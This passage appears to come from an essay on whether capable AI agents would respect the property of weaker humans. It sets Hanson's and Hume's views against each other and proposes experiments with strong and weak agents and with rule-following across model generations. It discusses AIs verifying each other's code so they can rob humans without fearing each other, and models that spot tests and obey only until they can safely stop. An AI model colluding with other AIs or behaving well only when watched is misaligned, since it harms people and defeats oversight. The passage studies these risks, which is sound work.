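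This possibility also weakens Hanson's argument, which holds only if machines depend on a general law and robbing people would damage that law. If machines can check each other's intentions directly, they may not need courts or public confidence in property. They could watch another machine rob a person, inspect its code and see that it would never rob them.

People could gain something from the same technique by making promises through programs. For example, a company could have an AI's reward paid out automatically by software that the AI could read. The AI would no longer have to guess whether the company meant to pay. But people would still control the computer running the software, and the AI would have to trust them not to switch it off. The method also wouldn't help people verify the AI's side of the bargain, unless a second AI that they trusted read the first one's code for them.

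### What evidence could settle the dispute

Hanson and Hume predict different reactions from strong agents when one of them robs a weak agent. Researchers could test these predictions with a group of strong agents that trade with each other for many rounds and several weak agents that own property but can't retaliate. One rule would protect everybody's property. After a strong agent robbed a weak one, the researchers would measure how much trade the robber lost with the other strong agents. They could use that loss to estimate the reaction that the earlier table depends on.

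They would then vary whether the weak agents produce anything useful, whether the strong agents know that some of them will later become weak or that none will, and whether the strong agents can read each other's instructions. If Hanson is right, robbers should lose trade even when their victims produce nothing, especially if any strong agent could later become weak. If Hume is right, robbers should lose less trade as their victims become less useful. If they also lost less trade when the strong agents could read each other's instructions, that would support the worry about program equilibrium.

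Language models might defend the weak only because human stories usually favor the weak. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with neutral labels, and with agents that learn from scratch, like those that learned to avoid poisonous berries. Studying more human history would also help, particularly groups that stopped being useful to a stronger group with a well-developed law of its own. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence, including less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two had long traded. But in most such cases, each side could still hurt the other.

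The most useful evidence about built-in obedience would be whether it declines as models become more capable. Researchers could give each new generation of models the same rules, in situations where breaking them brings a large benefit and the models have good reason to think nobody will notice. A decline would be a strong warning, but steady obedience would be weaker evidence that more capable models would keep obeying, because a model that recognised the test could obey until it no longer had to. To rule that out, researchers would need to see from a model's internal workings why it obeyed, and to show that their methods could expose a model they had deliberately trained to break rules when it expected not to be caught.
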